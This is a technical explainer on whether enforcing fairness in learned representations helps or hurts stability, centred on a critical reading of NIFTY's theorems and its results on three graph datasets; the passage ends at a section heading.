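# Fairness and stability in learned representations: does enforcing one help or hurt the other?

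## The two properties and how each is measured

An encoder is the part of a machine-learning model that turns an input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called a representation. The input may be a loan application, a photograph, or a person's position in a social network. A classifier then uses the vector to make a decision, such as whether to approve the loan. Fairness roughly means that the vector, or the decisions based on it, should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Stability means that a small change to the input should produce only a small change in the output. Researchers disagree about whether enforcing one property makes the other easier or harder to obtain, partly because each term can mean several things.

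People try to build these properties into the vector because one encoder can serve many classifiers. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to outside vendors and cannot supervise what they do. A vendor may be indifferent, wanting accurate predictions whether or not they are fair, or adversarial, wanting to discriminate. If the vector holds no usable trace of the sensitive attribute, neither kind of vendor can discriminate by it, whatever classifier they train. The split between owner and vendor goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), whose example was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments and a credit card company that used the segment to choose which card to offer. However, *The Frontiers of Fairness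 in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) points out that a later user may be able to recover the attribute with a stronger model than the one used to remove it.

A lender has reason to want the same encoder to be stable, because applicants round their income, mistype a field or slightly misstate a figure, and a decision that depends on such details is hard to defend. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) notes that banks increasingly rely on models that directly affect customers, and that regulators are scrutinizing them more closely. He lists fairness and robustness among five properties that the field hopes to achieve simultaneously, but argues that work on one often damages another.

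### Six properties called fairness

A is the sensitive attribute, coded 0 or 1, and X is the rest of a loan applicant's record. Z is the vector the encoder produces. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 for someone who would repay, and Ŷ is the prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval.

Flip invariance asks that the output stay the same when only the recorded attribute changes:

enc(X, A = 0) = enc(X, A = 1)

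If a bank enters the same application twice, once marked male and once marked female, both entries get the same vector. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, call this counterfactual fairness, as do several other papers on graphs (networks in which each node is a person and each edge a link between two people). The term has an older and more demanding sense. For Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a prediction is fair if it would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to the other group, and everything that the attribute causes may change along with it:

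P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction in a world where the attribute had been a′. Suppose women in some region have short credit histories because banks long refused them accounts. Flipping the sex field leaves the short history unchanged, while the causal version requires estimating how long the history would have been if the applicant had been a man. Unlike the plain flip, this estimate depends on a causal model of the data.

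Group independence concerns the whole distribution of vectors. For every set S of possible vectors,

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1)

Someone who saw only the bank's vectors could then tell men from women no better than by guessing from the share of each among the applicants. This is close to the original aim of fair representation learning, which was to remove whatever identifies group membership and keep as much of the rest as possible. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) traces that aim to Zemel and colleagues in 2013.

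The demographic parity gap looks only at decisions:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

A bank that approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other has a gap of 0.4. Group independence makes this gap zero for every classifier that reads only Z. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives this as the idea behind the whole approach, and *FairNVT* (2026), a recent method for image models, states it as a proposition. A zero gap for one classifier does not imply group independence, because that classifier may happen to approve equal shares of both groups from vectors that still reveal the group.

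The equal opportunity gap, from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, restricts the comparison to people who deserve the good outcome:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)|

Equal opportunity requires that, among applicants who would repay, men and women have the same chance of getting a loan. It doesn't constrain decisions about applicants who would default. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove that even when the demographic parity gap is exactly zero, the signed difference in opportunity can take any value from −1 to 1. For an extreme case, suppose half of each group would repay, and a bank approves exactly the men who would repay and the women who would not. It approves 50% of each group, so parity holds, but every creditworthy man gets a loan and no creditworthy woman does.

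Accuracy parity asks for equal error rates:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 1)

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents accuracy parity as an alternative to demographic parity that does not rule out a perfect predictor. But accuracy parity treats all mistakes alike. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. If the bank's only errors are refusing 10 men who would repay and approving 10 women who would not, its error rate is 10% for each group, so accuracy parity holds. The equal opportunity gap is still 0.2, because the bank approves 80% of the men who would repay and all of the women who would.

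Individual fairness drops groups altogether. Dwork and colleagues let M(x) be the probabilities of each outcome for person x, let d be a measure of how dissimilar two people are for the task at hand, let D be a distance between distributions, and require for every pair

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

If d is the difference in creditworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1, two applicants who differ by 0.05 may differ by at most 5 percentage points in their chances of approval. What counts as fair therefore depends on who chooses d. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator or civil rights organisation setting it publicly, while Chouldechova and Roth object that agreeing on d would itself require solving a hard problem in fairness. Some encoders replace d with a yes-or-no rule for who counts as similar and provide a certificate, which is a proof that everyone similar to a given person gets the same decision.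 A classifier that treats all applicants identically satisfies the inequality for any d.

Authors call all of these properties "fairness", often without a qualifier. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* lists ten papers that treat demographic parity as the default meaning, while Agarwal and colleagues use the word to mean flip invariance. It is therefore hard to interpret a result that fairness helps or harms stability without knowing which formula the experiment used.

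### Stability, random and worst-case

The standard definition of stability is an inequality of the same shape as the one for individual fairness. An encoder is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖enc(x′) − enc(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

The bars denote length, usually Euclidean distance. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A smaller value means a smoother map. Stability uses the distance between the numbers in the records, whereas individual fairness uses a metric d that someone chooses to reflect which differences ought to matter. If d puts a man and a woman with identical finances at distance zero, individual fairness includes flip invariance. The ordinary distance between records does not have this effect.

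*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) goes further and rewrites the group criteria as kinds of stability too. In the earlier bank example, 80% of one group and 40% of the other are approved. If a share π of applicants comes from the second group, the overall approval rate is 0.8 − 0.4π. As π rises from 0 to 1, this rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the size of the fall is exactly the parity gap. This result concerns changes in who applies. It does not limit how much a decision can change when a typing error alters one person's record, which is what stability means in most of this literature.

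How the small change comes about also matters. A random perturbation adds noise without regard to the model. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the one that raises the model's loss (its measure of error during training) the most within a size limit ε:

x† = the x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that maximises loss(x′, y)

Worst-case changes to the input can affect a model much more than random ones of the same size. Suppose a credit score adds up 100 fields with a weight of 0.1 each. If every field moves by ε in a random direction, the movements mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about ε. If someone chooses the directions so that every movement pushes the score the same way, it shifts by 10ε. A model can therefore appear stable under random noise and still fail under attack. The usual summary of worst-case performance is robust error, the share of inputs that the model already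 gets wrong or would get wrong after some perturbation within the limit.

### Tools for enforcing them

Spectral normalisation acts on the weights of a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, σ(W). Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replace W by W/σ(W), so that no layer stretches anything by more than 1. If the functions between layers do not stretch either, the Lipschitz constant of the network is at most the product of the layers' values:

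L ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₖ)

After normalisation this product is 1. The method takes little computation because power iteration, a short iterative procedure, estimates σ(W) without fully decomposing the matrix. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a softer variant by Yoshida and Miyato, which adds a penalty on large singular values to the training loss instead of normalising the weights. The product is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and for ordinary networks it is often very loose. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

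Adversarial training acts on the data. At each step it replaces the training inputs with perturbed versions that raise the loss, and then updates the model on those as if they were ordinary examples. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(X + δ), Y) ]

The common way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each input field, moves every field a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any field that has left the permitted range, and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses a classical optimisation theorem to justify the outer update if the inner search finds the maximum. In practice the search may not come close, and an experiment's stated ε does not always describe the attack used in training. Rivas and Frank set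 a limit of 0.3 standard deviations on each numeric field of a census dataset, but they acknowledge that training took only ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so no field moved by more than 0.1.

Noise augmentation changes the input at random. NIFTY, a system from Agarwal and colleagues, perturbs each non-sensitive field with probability 0.1, drops each edge of the graph with probability 0.001, and trains the encoder to give the noisy copy and the original similar vectors. It also trains the encoder to give the original and a copy with the sensitive attribute flipped similar vectors.

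On the fairness side, the simplest tool is a penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows with a group gap. Training needs a smooth quantity, so the term usually compares average predicted probabilities instead of decisions:

loss + λ · (mean probability for A = 0 − mean probability for A = 1)²

The weight λ sets how much the gap counts. Rivas and Frank instead set a ceiling on the squared gap and increase the penalty only when the model exceeds it. With either method, a small gap in probabilities does not guarantee a small gap in decisions. If a model gives every man a probability of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the gap in probabilities is only 0.02, but a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 lends to all of the men and none of the women.

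The last tool is a second network, called the adversary, that is trained to predict the attribute from Z while the encoder is trained to make it fail. Unlike adversarial training, this method does not alter the input. Madras and colleagues score the adversary by adding the shares of group 0 and group 1 that it identifies correctly and subtracting 1, so that blind guessing scores zero. They prove that the best possible score is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any classifier that reads Z. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of men and 40% of women. An adversary that guesses "man" for every approval and "woman" for every refusal would be right for 80% of men and 60% of women, and would score 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which equals the gap. The best adversary does at least as well. A trained adversary may be weaker than the best one, so its failure does not guarantee that the gap is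 small.

### Counting changed labels

Papers on graphs mostly report two simpler numbers, which Agarwal and colleagues define on a held-out test set:

unfairness score = share of test cases whose predicted label changes when the sensitive attribute is flipped

instability score = share of test cases whose predicted label changes when random noise is added to the attributes

The first score is also used outside graphs, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, lists it among the variants of counterfactual fairness. Both scores are easy to compute and compare because each is a percentage of the same test cases. They are also coarse, because they count only changes in the label. A bank that refuses every applicant therefore gets zero on both, the best possible score. A flip can move an applicant's vector a long way without affecting the score, while a tiny movement counts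 in full if it carries an applicant across the decision boundary. The instability score measures only random noise, and it depends on how much noise the experimenter adds.

### A linear encoder

The smallest useful example has two inputs, income in standard deviations and a sensitive attribute s equal to 0 or 1, and one output:

z = a · income + b · s

The flip effect is |b|, the amount z changes when s is flipped. The Lipschitz constant is √(a² + b²), because z changes fastest when income and s change in the proportion a to b. Four choices of weights give the following values.

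| a | b | Flip effect | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 11.2 |

With weights (10, 0) the encoder is perfectly flip invariant and has a large Lipschitz constant. With (0.5, 0.5) it has the smallest constant of the four and still responds to the attribute. Either property can hold without the other. There is a one-way link, in that the flip effect can never exceed the Lipschitz constant, since a flip is a change of size 1 in the input. But the constant only caps the effect, and to force the effect to zero by this route one would have to make the encoder ignore income as well. (Even a flip effect of zero does not give group independence if income itself differs between the groups.)

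The flip effects in the table are misleading because they don't account for the weight on income. With weights (0.5, 0.5), switching s changes the output as much as a full standard deviation of income does, while with (10, 5) it changes the output half as much. Relative to income, which is the information a lender wants, the "unstable" encoder therefore depends less on the attribute than the "stable" one. Spectral normalisation shows this by dividing each pair of weights by √(a² + b²), which gives all four encoders a constant of 1. The first two become the same encoder. The third becomes (0.71, 0.71), so its flip effect rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and the fourth becomes (0.89, 0.45).

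A Lipschitz constant can mislead because it depends on the scale of z. Multiplying z by 0.01 lowers the constant of the (10, 5) encoder from 11.2 to 0.112, but a classifier that approved everyone with z above 20 can make the same decisions by approving everyone with z above 0.2. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing any classification network's output by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of at most 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness to attack. The scale of z matters if something downstream has a fixed size, such as noise added to z or a limit on the classifier's weights. Otherwise, a low constant is meaningful only relative to the distance between the classes.

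Rescaling does not change the ratio of the margin to L, where the margin is the distance between a person's score and the decision threshold. No perturbation smaller than this ratio can change the decision. An applicant with s = 0 and an income of 2.5 gets z = 25 from the (10, 5) encoder. The threshold is 20, so the margin is 5 and the ratio is 5/11.2, or about 0.45. Multiplying the scores and threshold by 0.01 reduces the margin to 0.05 and L to 0.112, so the ratio stays about 0.45.

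## The case that one objective serves both

Agarwal and colleagues argue that fairness and stability are the same requirement applied to different parts of the input. By fairness they mean flip invariance, so they treat switching a person's sensitive attribute as one more perturbation, like adding noise to their record or removing some of their links to other people. Training that makes an encoder insensitive to perturbations should then make it insensitive to flips too. Their system NIFTY (from "unifying fairness and stability") applies this idea to graphs through both the training objective and a limit on the encoder's weights.

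A similar argument is common in work on individual fairness. *GRAPHGINI* (2024) describes the Lipschitz constant as the most widely used tool for individual fairness in graph networks. If the constant is small, two people whose inputs are close get vectors that are close. The prediction depends only on the vector, so they will probably get similar predictions. The measure of distance between people can depend on the application. For example, it can be based on how many friends they share.

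This reasoning is limited because a Lipschitz constant caps the effect of a flip but does not remove it, as the linear encoder in the previous section showed.

### How a graph network uses the attribute

A graph neural network computes each person's vector from their own record and the records of the people they are linked to. Agarwal and colleagues write one layer as

h_u(new) = σ( W_a · h_u + W_n · Σ h_v )

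Here h_u is the current vector for person u, which starts as their record, and the sum runs over u's neighbours v. The matrices W_a and W_n hold the weights on the person's own vector and on the neighbours' vectors, respectively. The function σ is a simple nonlinear one, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. (The previous section used σ(W) for the largest singular value of a matrix W, which is written ‖W‖ below.) With two layers, a person's vector also depends on the neighbours of their neighbours.

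The sensitive attribute can thus reach a person's vector through their own record and through the records of their neighbours, who often belong to the same group. Agarwal and colleagues note that adding up neighbours' records tends to give members of a group similar vectors, so predictions may follow group membership closely.

### The training objective

At each training step NIFTY makes altered copies of the graph. One alteration adds noise to the non-sensitive fields:

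x̃ = x + r ∘ δ

The mask r selects each field with a fixed probability, the noise δ is drawn from a normal distribution, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so only the selected fields change. Another alteration flips the sensitive attribute between 0 and 1 and leaves the other fields unchanged. The last deletes a small random share of the links. In *Fair graph representation learning*, Franco, D'Amato and colleagues (2024) intend the noise and deleted links to produce stability and the flips to produce fairness.

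The same encoder processes the original graph and the altered copies, an arrangement known as a Siamese network. Let z be a person's original vector and z̃ their vector in an altered copy. A small linear network t, called the predictor, tries to turn each vector into the other, and the similarity loss measures how far it misses:

L_s = E[ ½ · D(t(z), sg(z̃)) + ½ · D(t(z̃), sg(z)) ]

D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. The operation sg, short for stop-gradient, treats the vector inside it as a constant during the update. The first term therefore moves t(z) towards z̃ but not z̃ towards t(z), and the second term does the reverse. Without stop-gradient, Siamese networks tend to learn a trivial solution that gives every input the same vector.

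NIFTY adds this to the ordinary classification loss L_c, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability:

L = (1 − λ) · L_c + λ · L_s

Agarwal and colleagues use a single λ for both noise and flips, so raising it to get more fairness also enforces stability more strongly. They set λ to 0.6 in their main experiments.

A low similarity loss does not guarantee flip invariance. One reason is that cosine distance ignores length. If a flip turns the vector (1, 1) into (2, 2), the distance is zero, but a classifier can still tell the two apart. Another is that the predictor might learn to undo the flip. Suppose the encoder stores the attribute in its second coordinate, as +1 for men and −1 for women, and the predictor reverses the sign of that coordinate. The predictor then turns every vector into its flipped counterpart, so the loss on flips is zero even though the vector still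 encodes the attribute. Here the stability part of the objective supports the fairness part. The noisy copies prevent this solution because they keep the original attribute, so a predictor that reversed the sign would fail to match them.

Later systems also compare a graph with altered copies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) groups NIFTY with other methods based on "fair augmentation". Some of these methods extend this comparison to contrastive learning, where the encoder learns mainly from comparisons between copies.

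NIFTY also applies spectral normalisation to W_a in every layer, but it leaves the neighbour weights W_n unchanged.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem states that NIFTY's encoder is stable. To prove it, Agarwal and colleagues compare a person u with a perturbed version ũ and subtract one layer's output from the other. If σ does not stretch anything, the difference after layer k satisfies

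‖h̃ᵏ − hᵏ‖ ≤ ‖ W_a · (h̃ᵏ⁻¹ − hᵏ⁻¹) + W_n · (sum over ũ's neighbours − sum over u's neighbours) ‖

They then drop the second term, on the grounds that NIFTY deletes very few links and the two sums are therefore almost equal. The remaining term is at most ‖W_a‖ times the difference after the previous layer. Repeating the step for all K layers gives

‖enc(ũ) − enc(u)‖ ≤ ‖W_a¹‖ · ‖W_a²‖ · … · ‖W_aᴷ‖ · ‖b̃ − b‖

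where b lists the person's fields and links before the change and b̃ lists them afterwards.

The second theorem applies this bound to fairness. A flip changes one entry of b from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so ‖b̃ − b‖ = 1 and

‖enc(flipped u) − enc(u)‖ ≤ ‖W_a¹‖ · ‖W_a²‖ · … · ‖W_aᴷ‖

Stability and fairness are formally connected because any limit on how strongly an encoder responds to changes of a given size also limits how strongly it responds to a flip of the sensitive attribute.

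After normalisation every factor in the product is 1, so the theorem guarantees only that a flip has an effect of at most 1. An encoder can satisfy this bound and still depend entirely on the sensitive attribute. For example, a single layer with one output could have a weight of 1 on the person's own attribute and 0 on everything else. Its norm is already 1, so normalisation does not change it, and its output is a copy of the attribute. The bound doubles if the two groups are coded as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, because a flip is then a change of size 2.

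Whether a movement of 1 can change a decision depends on the classifier, whose weights NIFTY does not limit. Suppose the classifier computes a score w · z and the length of w is 4. A flip can then move the score by up to 4. An applicant who is 5 points above the threshold will keep the same decision, but the theorem does not guarantee this for one who is 3 points above it. Agarwal and colleagues also state that if the vector is exactly flip invariant, so is every classifier that uses it. This is true because identical inputs give identical outputs, but their proof instead assumes group independence, which neither implies flip invariance nor follows from it.

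The treatment of neighbours is a more serious weakness in the stability proof. A low probability of deleting a link means that most people keep all their links, but it doesn't limit the effect of losing one. Suppose W_n puts a weight of 0.5 on a neighbour's income and 0.1 on the neighbour's attribute. Deleting a link to someone with an income of 2 and an attribute of 1 changes the sum by 1.1, but according to the theorem, deleting one link can change the output by at most 1. Such deletions are also not especially rare. In one of the graphs that Agarwal and colleagues use, people have about 96 links on average. At a deletion rate of 0.001, someone with that many links has about a 9% chance of losing at least one in any altered copy.

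The fairness theorem fares better, because switching a person's attribute deletes no links. In a one-layer network, the switch also leaves their neighbours' records unchanged, so the dropped term is exactly zero and the theorem holds. With two layers, the theorem can fail. Suppose Ana and Ben are each other's only neighbours and every weight is 1. When Ana's attribute switches from 0 to 1, her first-layer value rises by 1, and so does Ben's, because his includes her record. The second layer adds the two values, so Ana's output rises by 2, twice the theorem's limit. The published experiments avoid this problem because all their encoders had one layer.

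The theorem is also limited to switching one person's attribute, whereas Franco and colleagues describe NIFTY's augmentation as switching the attribute of every person in the graph at once. Even a one-layer network then receives changed records from all the neighbours. If 40 neighbours switch from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of 0.1 on the attribute, they add 4 to the output, and the bound of 1 does not cover this change. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), a survey, describes a later system called GEAR that deals with neighbours through training instead. It alters the attributes of a person and of the people around them, and penalises any difference between the resulting vectors.

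The gap is smaller for the graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used design. As Franco and colleagues write it, a GCN layer uses one weight matrix Θ for both a person's own record and their neighbours' records:

H = Â · X · Θ

X contains everyone's records, and GCN averages over links using a matrix whose largest singular value is 1. If Θ is normalised as well, the total change in H cannot exceed the total change in X, both measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. When all N people flip, the total change in X is √N, so the root-mean-square change in H per person is at most 1. A version of the fairness bound therefore holds for GCN even when everyone flips, but it limits only an average, and individual representations may change by more.

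*Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (2025) tries to improve on earlier Lipschitz bounds, which it describes as loose, by deriving one in which each layer's factor combines two weight matrices. However, it is mainly concerned with keeping training from fluctuating, which is what "stable" means there, and its fairness goal is to reduce gaps between groups.

Jia and Zhang (2023), in *Promoting Fairness in GNNs*, compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, for the whole network and add a penalty on its size to the training loss. They don't multiply layer by layer because the errors accumulate and the product can be far from the true constant. Their Jacobian covers only the effect of a person's own fields on that person's output, so it too leaves out the influence of neighbours.

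Jia and Zhang want fairness to preserve the order of similarity, so if person i resembles j more than k in the input, the same should hold in the output. They argue that a Lipschitz limit promotes this, but the limit does not ensure it. Suppose i, j and k are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the encoder sends them to 0, 1 and 0. No distance grows, so the Lipschitz constant can be 1, yet k is now closer to i than j is.

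### Results on three datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY on three graphs they built from tables of records. German credit contains 1,000 bank clients, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and the task is to separate good credit risks from bad ones. Recidivism contains 18,876 defendants released on bail, with race as the sensitive attribute, and the task is to predict who will commit a crime after release. Credit defaulter contains 30,000 people, with age as the sensitive attribute (25 or under versus over 25), and the task is to predict missed credit card payments.

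In each graph, a link means that two people's records are sufficiently similar, not that they are friends. A flip leaves the links unchanged. In *Biased Edge Dropout in NIFTY for Fair Graph Representation Learning*, Caldart, Pasa and colleagues (2022) found that 54% of links in Recidivism, 81% in German credit and 96% in Credit defaulter join people from the same group.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five kinds of graph network on each dataset, with and without NIFTY, and averaged the results over five runs. They report that NIFTY reduced the unfairness score (labels that change after a flip) by 92.01% and the instability score (labels that change after random noise) by 60.87% on average, both in relative terms. The table averages their published results separately for each dataset to show how much the gains vary. Its last column gives AUROC, the probability, as a percentage, that a model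 ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50.

| Dataset | Average fall in unfairness | Average fall in instability | Average change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 97.3% | 69.7% | −1.6 |
| Recidivism | 90.1% | 24.9% | −3.5 |
| Credit defaulter | 92.0% | 88.0% | −1.9 |

(All fifteen falls in unfairness average 93.1%, slightly more than the reported figure, which matches the average for Credit defaulter alone.)

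The fairness gains are large everywhere, but the stability gain on Recidivism is modest. The difference is clearest for GraphSAGE, one of the five networks. On Recidivism, NIFTY reduced its unfairness from 6.39% to 0.46%, while the share of its labels that noise changed fell from 41.24% to 25.66%. An encoder can evidently learn to ignore the attribute almost completely and still be sensitive to noise in other fields. This fits the view that one objective can improve both properties, but it counts against the stronger idea that the two are the same.

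Agarwal and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that NIFTY does not sacrifice predictive performance. AUROC fell in twelve of the fifteen comparisons, and some of the losses on Recidivism were large. There it fell from 86.52 to 81.40 for GCN and from 89.24 to 79.67 for a network called Infomax. In a separate test on German credit with a network called GIN, values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5 gave nearly perfect fairness and stability without reducing predictive performance. Even λ = 0.1 removed 94.29% of the unfairness. The main experiments used λ = 0.6, which is above this range, so some of the loss in AUROC may have been avoidable. However, low unfairness and instability scores could also mean that a network was giving almost everyone the same label.

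NIFTY's effect on group gaps was mixed. It does not target these gaps, but Agarwal and colleagues report that the demographic parity gap fell by 43.56% on average and the equal opportunity gap by 34.70%. They suggest that NIFTY removes information about the attribute from the vectors. But some gaps grew. For GraphSAGE on Recidivism, the parity gap rose from 1.82 to 6.43 percentage points and the opportunity gap from 2.16 to 5.23. Both gaps also grew for GCN on Credit defaulter, and the opportunity gap grew slightly for Infomax on Recidivism.

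The reported averages seem to leave these increases out, since counting each one as no change reproduces both figures to two decimal places. Including them lowers the average reductions to 25.7% for demographic parity and 23.3% for equal opportunity. The differences between groups still shrink on average, but GraphSAGE on Recidivism became far less sensitive to flips while its difference between groups more than tripled.

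Two later studies, by overlapping teams, reran NIFTY and got very different results. Caldart and colleagues mostly kept the original settings and came close to the published numbers for GCN, though on German credit this took 2,500 passes through the data instead of 1,000. With a low rate of link deletion, flips changed 0.30% of labels on German credit, 1.04% on Recidivism and 0.78% on Credit defaulter.

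Franco and colleagues searched for their own settings and chose the least unfair among models that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy. In their main comparison, flips changed about 9% of labels on German credit, 31% on Recidivism and 85% on Credit defaulter. Their setup differed from the original in that they trained for 100 passes and deleted at least 20% of links, far above the tiny rate that the stability proof assumes. Their networks also predicted worse, with an AUROC of about 59 on Credit defaulter against 71.92 in the original. Their results do not refute the published ones, but they show that NIFTY's loss alone does not make a network flip invariant, since the outcome depends heavily on how the network is trained.

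### Separating the components

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the two parts of NIFTY separately, using GCN on Recidivism:

| Version | Unfairness (%) | Instability (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 9.02 | 21.97 | 86.52 |
| Weight normalisation only | 2.61 | 13.69 | 80.02 |
| Training objective only | 1.64 | 13.98 | 84.83 |
| Both | 0.84 | 13.28 | 81.40 |

The training objective and normalisation each produced most of the improvement alone. Combining them barely reduced instability further, and the three modified versions differ by less than the variation between runs. The combination looks better for unfairness, but those results also vary widely (0.84 ± 0.68 with both parts and 1.64 ± 1.58 with the objective alone). Normalisation appears to account for most of the lost accuracy. Adding it to the training objective lowered AUROC from 84.83 to 81.40, and using it alone gave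 the lowest AUROC.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a 90.7% fall in unfairness as evidence for their theory that normalisation improves fairness, but that figure comes from the complete system. Normalisation alone reduced unfairness by 71%, which is still substantial. This result is informative because normalisation was designed purely for stability and treats the sensitive attribute like any other field, yet it made the network much less sensitive to flips of that attribute. However, it also lowered AUROC by 6.5 points, and a network that has lost useful information may respond less to every input.

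The experiment cannot show whether training for fairness makes a network more stable. The version with only the training objective still includes both flips and noise, so either could be responsible for the fall in instability. Answering the question would require one version trained with flips only and another with noise only, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report either in the main results or the appendix.

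### Systems built for only one property

The nearest substitute comes from two other systems that Agarwal and colleagues compared with NIFTY. RobustGCN is a variant of GCN designed to withstand attacks on the graph, and it gives the sensitive attribute no special treatment. FairGCN aims to reduce group gaps by training a GCN against an adversary that tries to recover the attribute, and it has no component for stability. Comparing each with plain GCN gives some idea of how pursuing only one property affects the other.

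| Dataset | System | Unfairness (%) | Instability (%) | Parity gap (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | GCN | 21.36 ± 6.70 | 11.84 ± 1.87 | 41.94 | 74.00 |
| German credit | RobustGCN | 7.68 ± 4.69 | 4.48 ± 1.07 | 25.78 | 71.06 |
| German credit | FairGCN | n/a | 7.84 ± 2.20 | 38.12 | 75.21 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 9.02 ± 3.04 | 21.97 ± 1.63 | 8.49 | 86.52 |
| Recidivism | RobustGCN | 2.61 ± 1.58 | 13.02 ± 6.06 | 5.36 | 87.25 |
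| Recidivism | FairGCN | n/a | 24.37 ± 2.33 | 6.51 | 87.55 |
| Credit defaulter | GCN | 2.04 ± 1.36 | 5.63 ± 0.98 | 10.76 | 72.97 |
| Credit defaulter | RobustGCN | 0.94 ± 0.60 | 1.68 ± 0.83 | 12.41 | 72.98 |
| Credit defaulter | FairGCN | n/a | 5.73 ± 0.60 | 15.86 | 72.69 |

(FairGCN has no unfairness score because it does not read the sensitive attribute, so a flip cannot affect it.)

The study's best evidence that stability helps with flip invariance comes from RobustGCN, which was 54% to 71% less sensitive to flips than plain GCN across the three datasets. On Recidivism and Credit defaulter it lost no AUROC, so a general loss of information is a less likely explanation than it is for weight normalisation.

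There is little evidence that enforcing fairness improves stability. FairGCN was more stable than plain GCN on German credit, slightly less stable on Recidivism and about the same on Credit defaulter. This is a weak test because FairGCN did little to improve fairness. It reduced the parity gap only slightly on German credit and had a larger gap than plain GCN on Credit defaulter. RobustGCN, which does not aim at fairness, had a smaller parity gap than FairGCN on every dataset. FairGCN also targets differences between groups, so its results don't show how training on flips alone would affect stability.

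This kind of asymmetry would make sense mathematically. Limiting an encoder's response to every small change also limits its response to changes in the sensitive attribute. If we only remove its response to that attribute, the encoder can still react strongly to all the other inputs, as the linear encoder with weights (10, 0) in the previous section does.

The comparison has other weaknesses. RobustGCN and FairGCN differ from GCN in architecture and settings, so something other than stability may have made RobustGCN less sensitive to flips. Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, especially on Credit defaulter, where the ranges for unfairness overlap. In the German credit example that Agarwal and colleagues publish with their code, noise changed 13.2% of RobustGCN's labels, well outside the published 4.48 ± 1.07 and more than the 11.6% for plain GCN.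 RobustGCN's AUROC in that run was only 62.3, but flips changed just 8.8% of its labels, compared with 29.6% for plain GCN. In this run, then, RobustGCN was less sensitive to flips without being more stable.

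## The case for one set of similar people, with a certificate

NIFTY limits how far a flip can move a person's vector, but it does not guarantee that anyone keeps the same decision. Another way to combine fairness and stability is to constrain the decision itself, using one rule for which people are similar. The rule allows both a different sensitive attribute and small differences in other fields. A person's similarity set contains every input that is similar to theirs under the rule, and the model must make the same decision for the whole set. A certificate is a proof that it does. If a model has certificates for most people and still predicts well, it is both fair and stable for those people, at least as the rule defines the terms.

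The idea comes from Dwork and colleagues. Their encoder assigns people to categories at random, with probabilities that depend on the person. They also proved that if two people's probabilities satisfy the fairness condition, anything a vendor later does using only the category satisfies it too. Suppose there are two market segments, and one applicant is assigned to the better one with probability 0.50 and a similar applicant with probability 0.55. A lender who sees only the segment cannot make the two applicants' chances of approval differ by more than 0.05.

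Most modern encoders are not random, so they lack this protection. A classifier's threshold can fall between the vectors of two similar people even if those vectors are close together, so the classifier needs its own guarantee.

### Training an encoder on a rule

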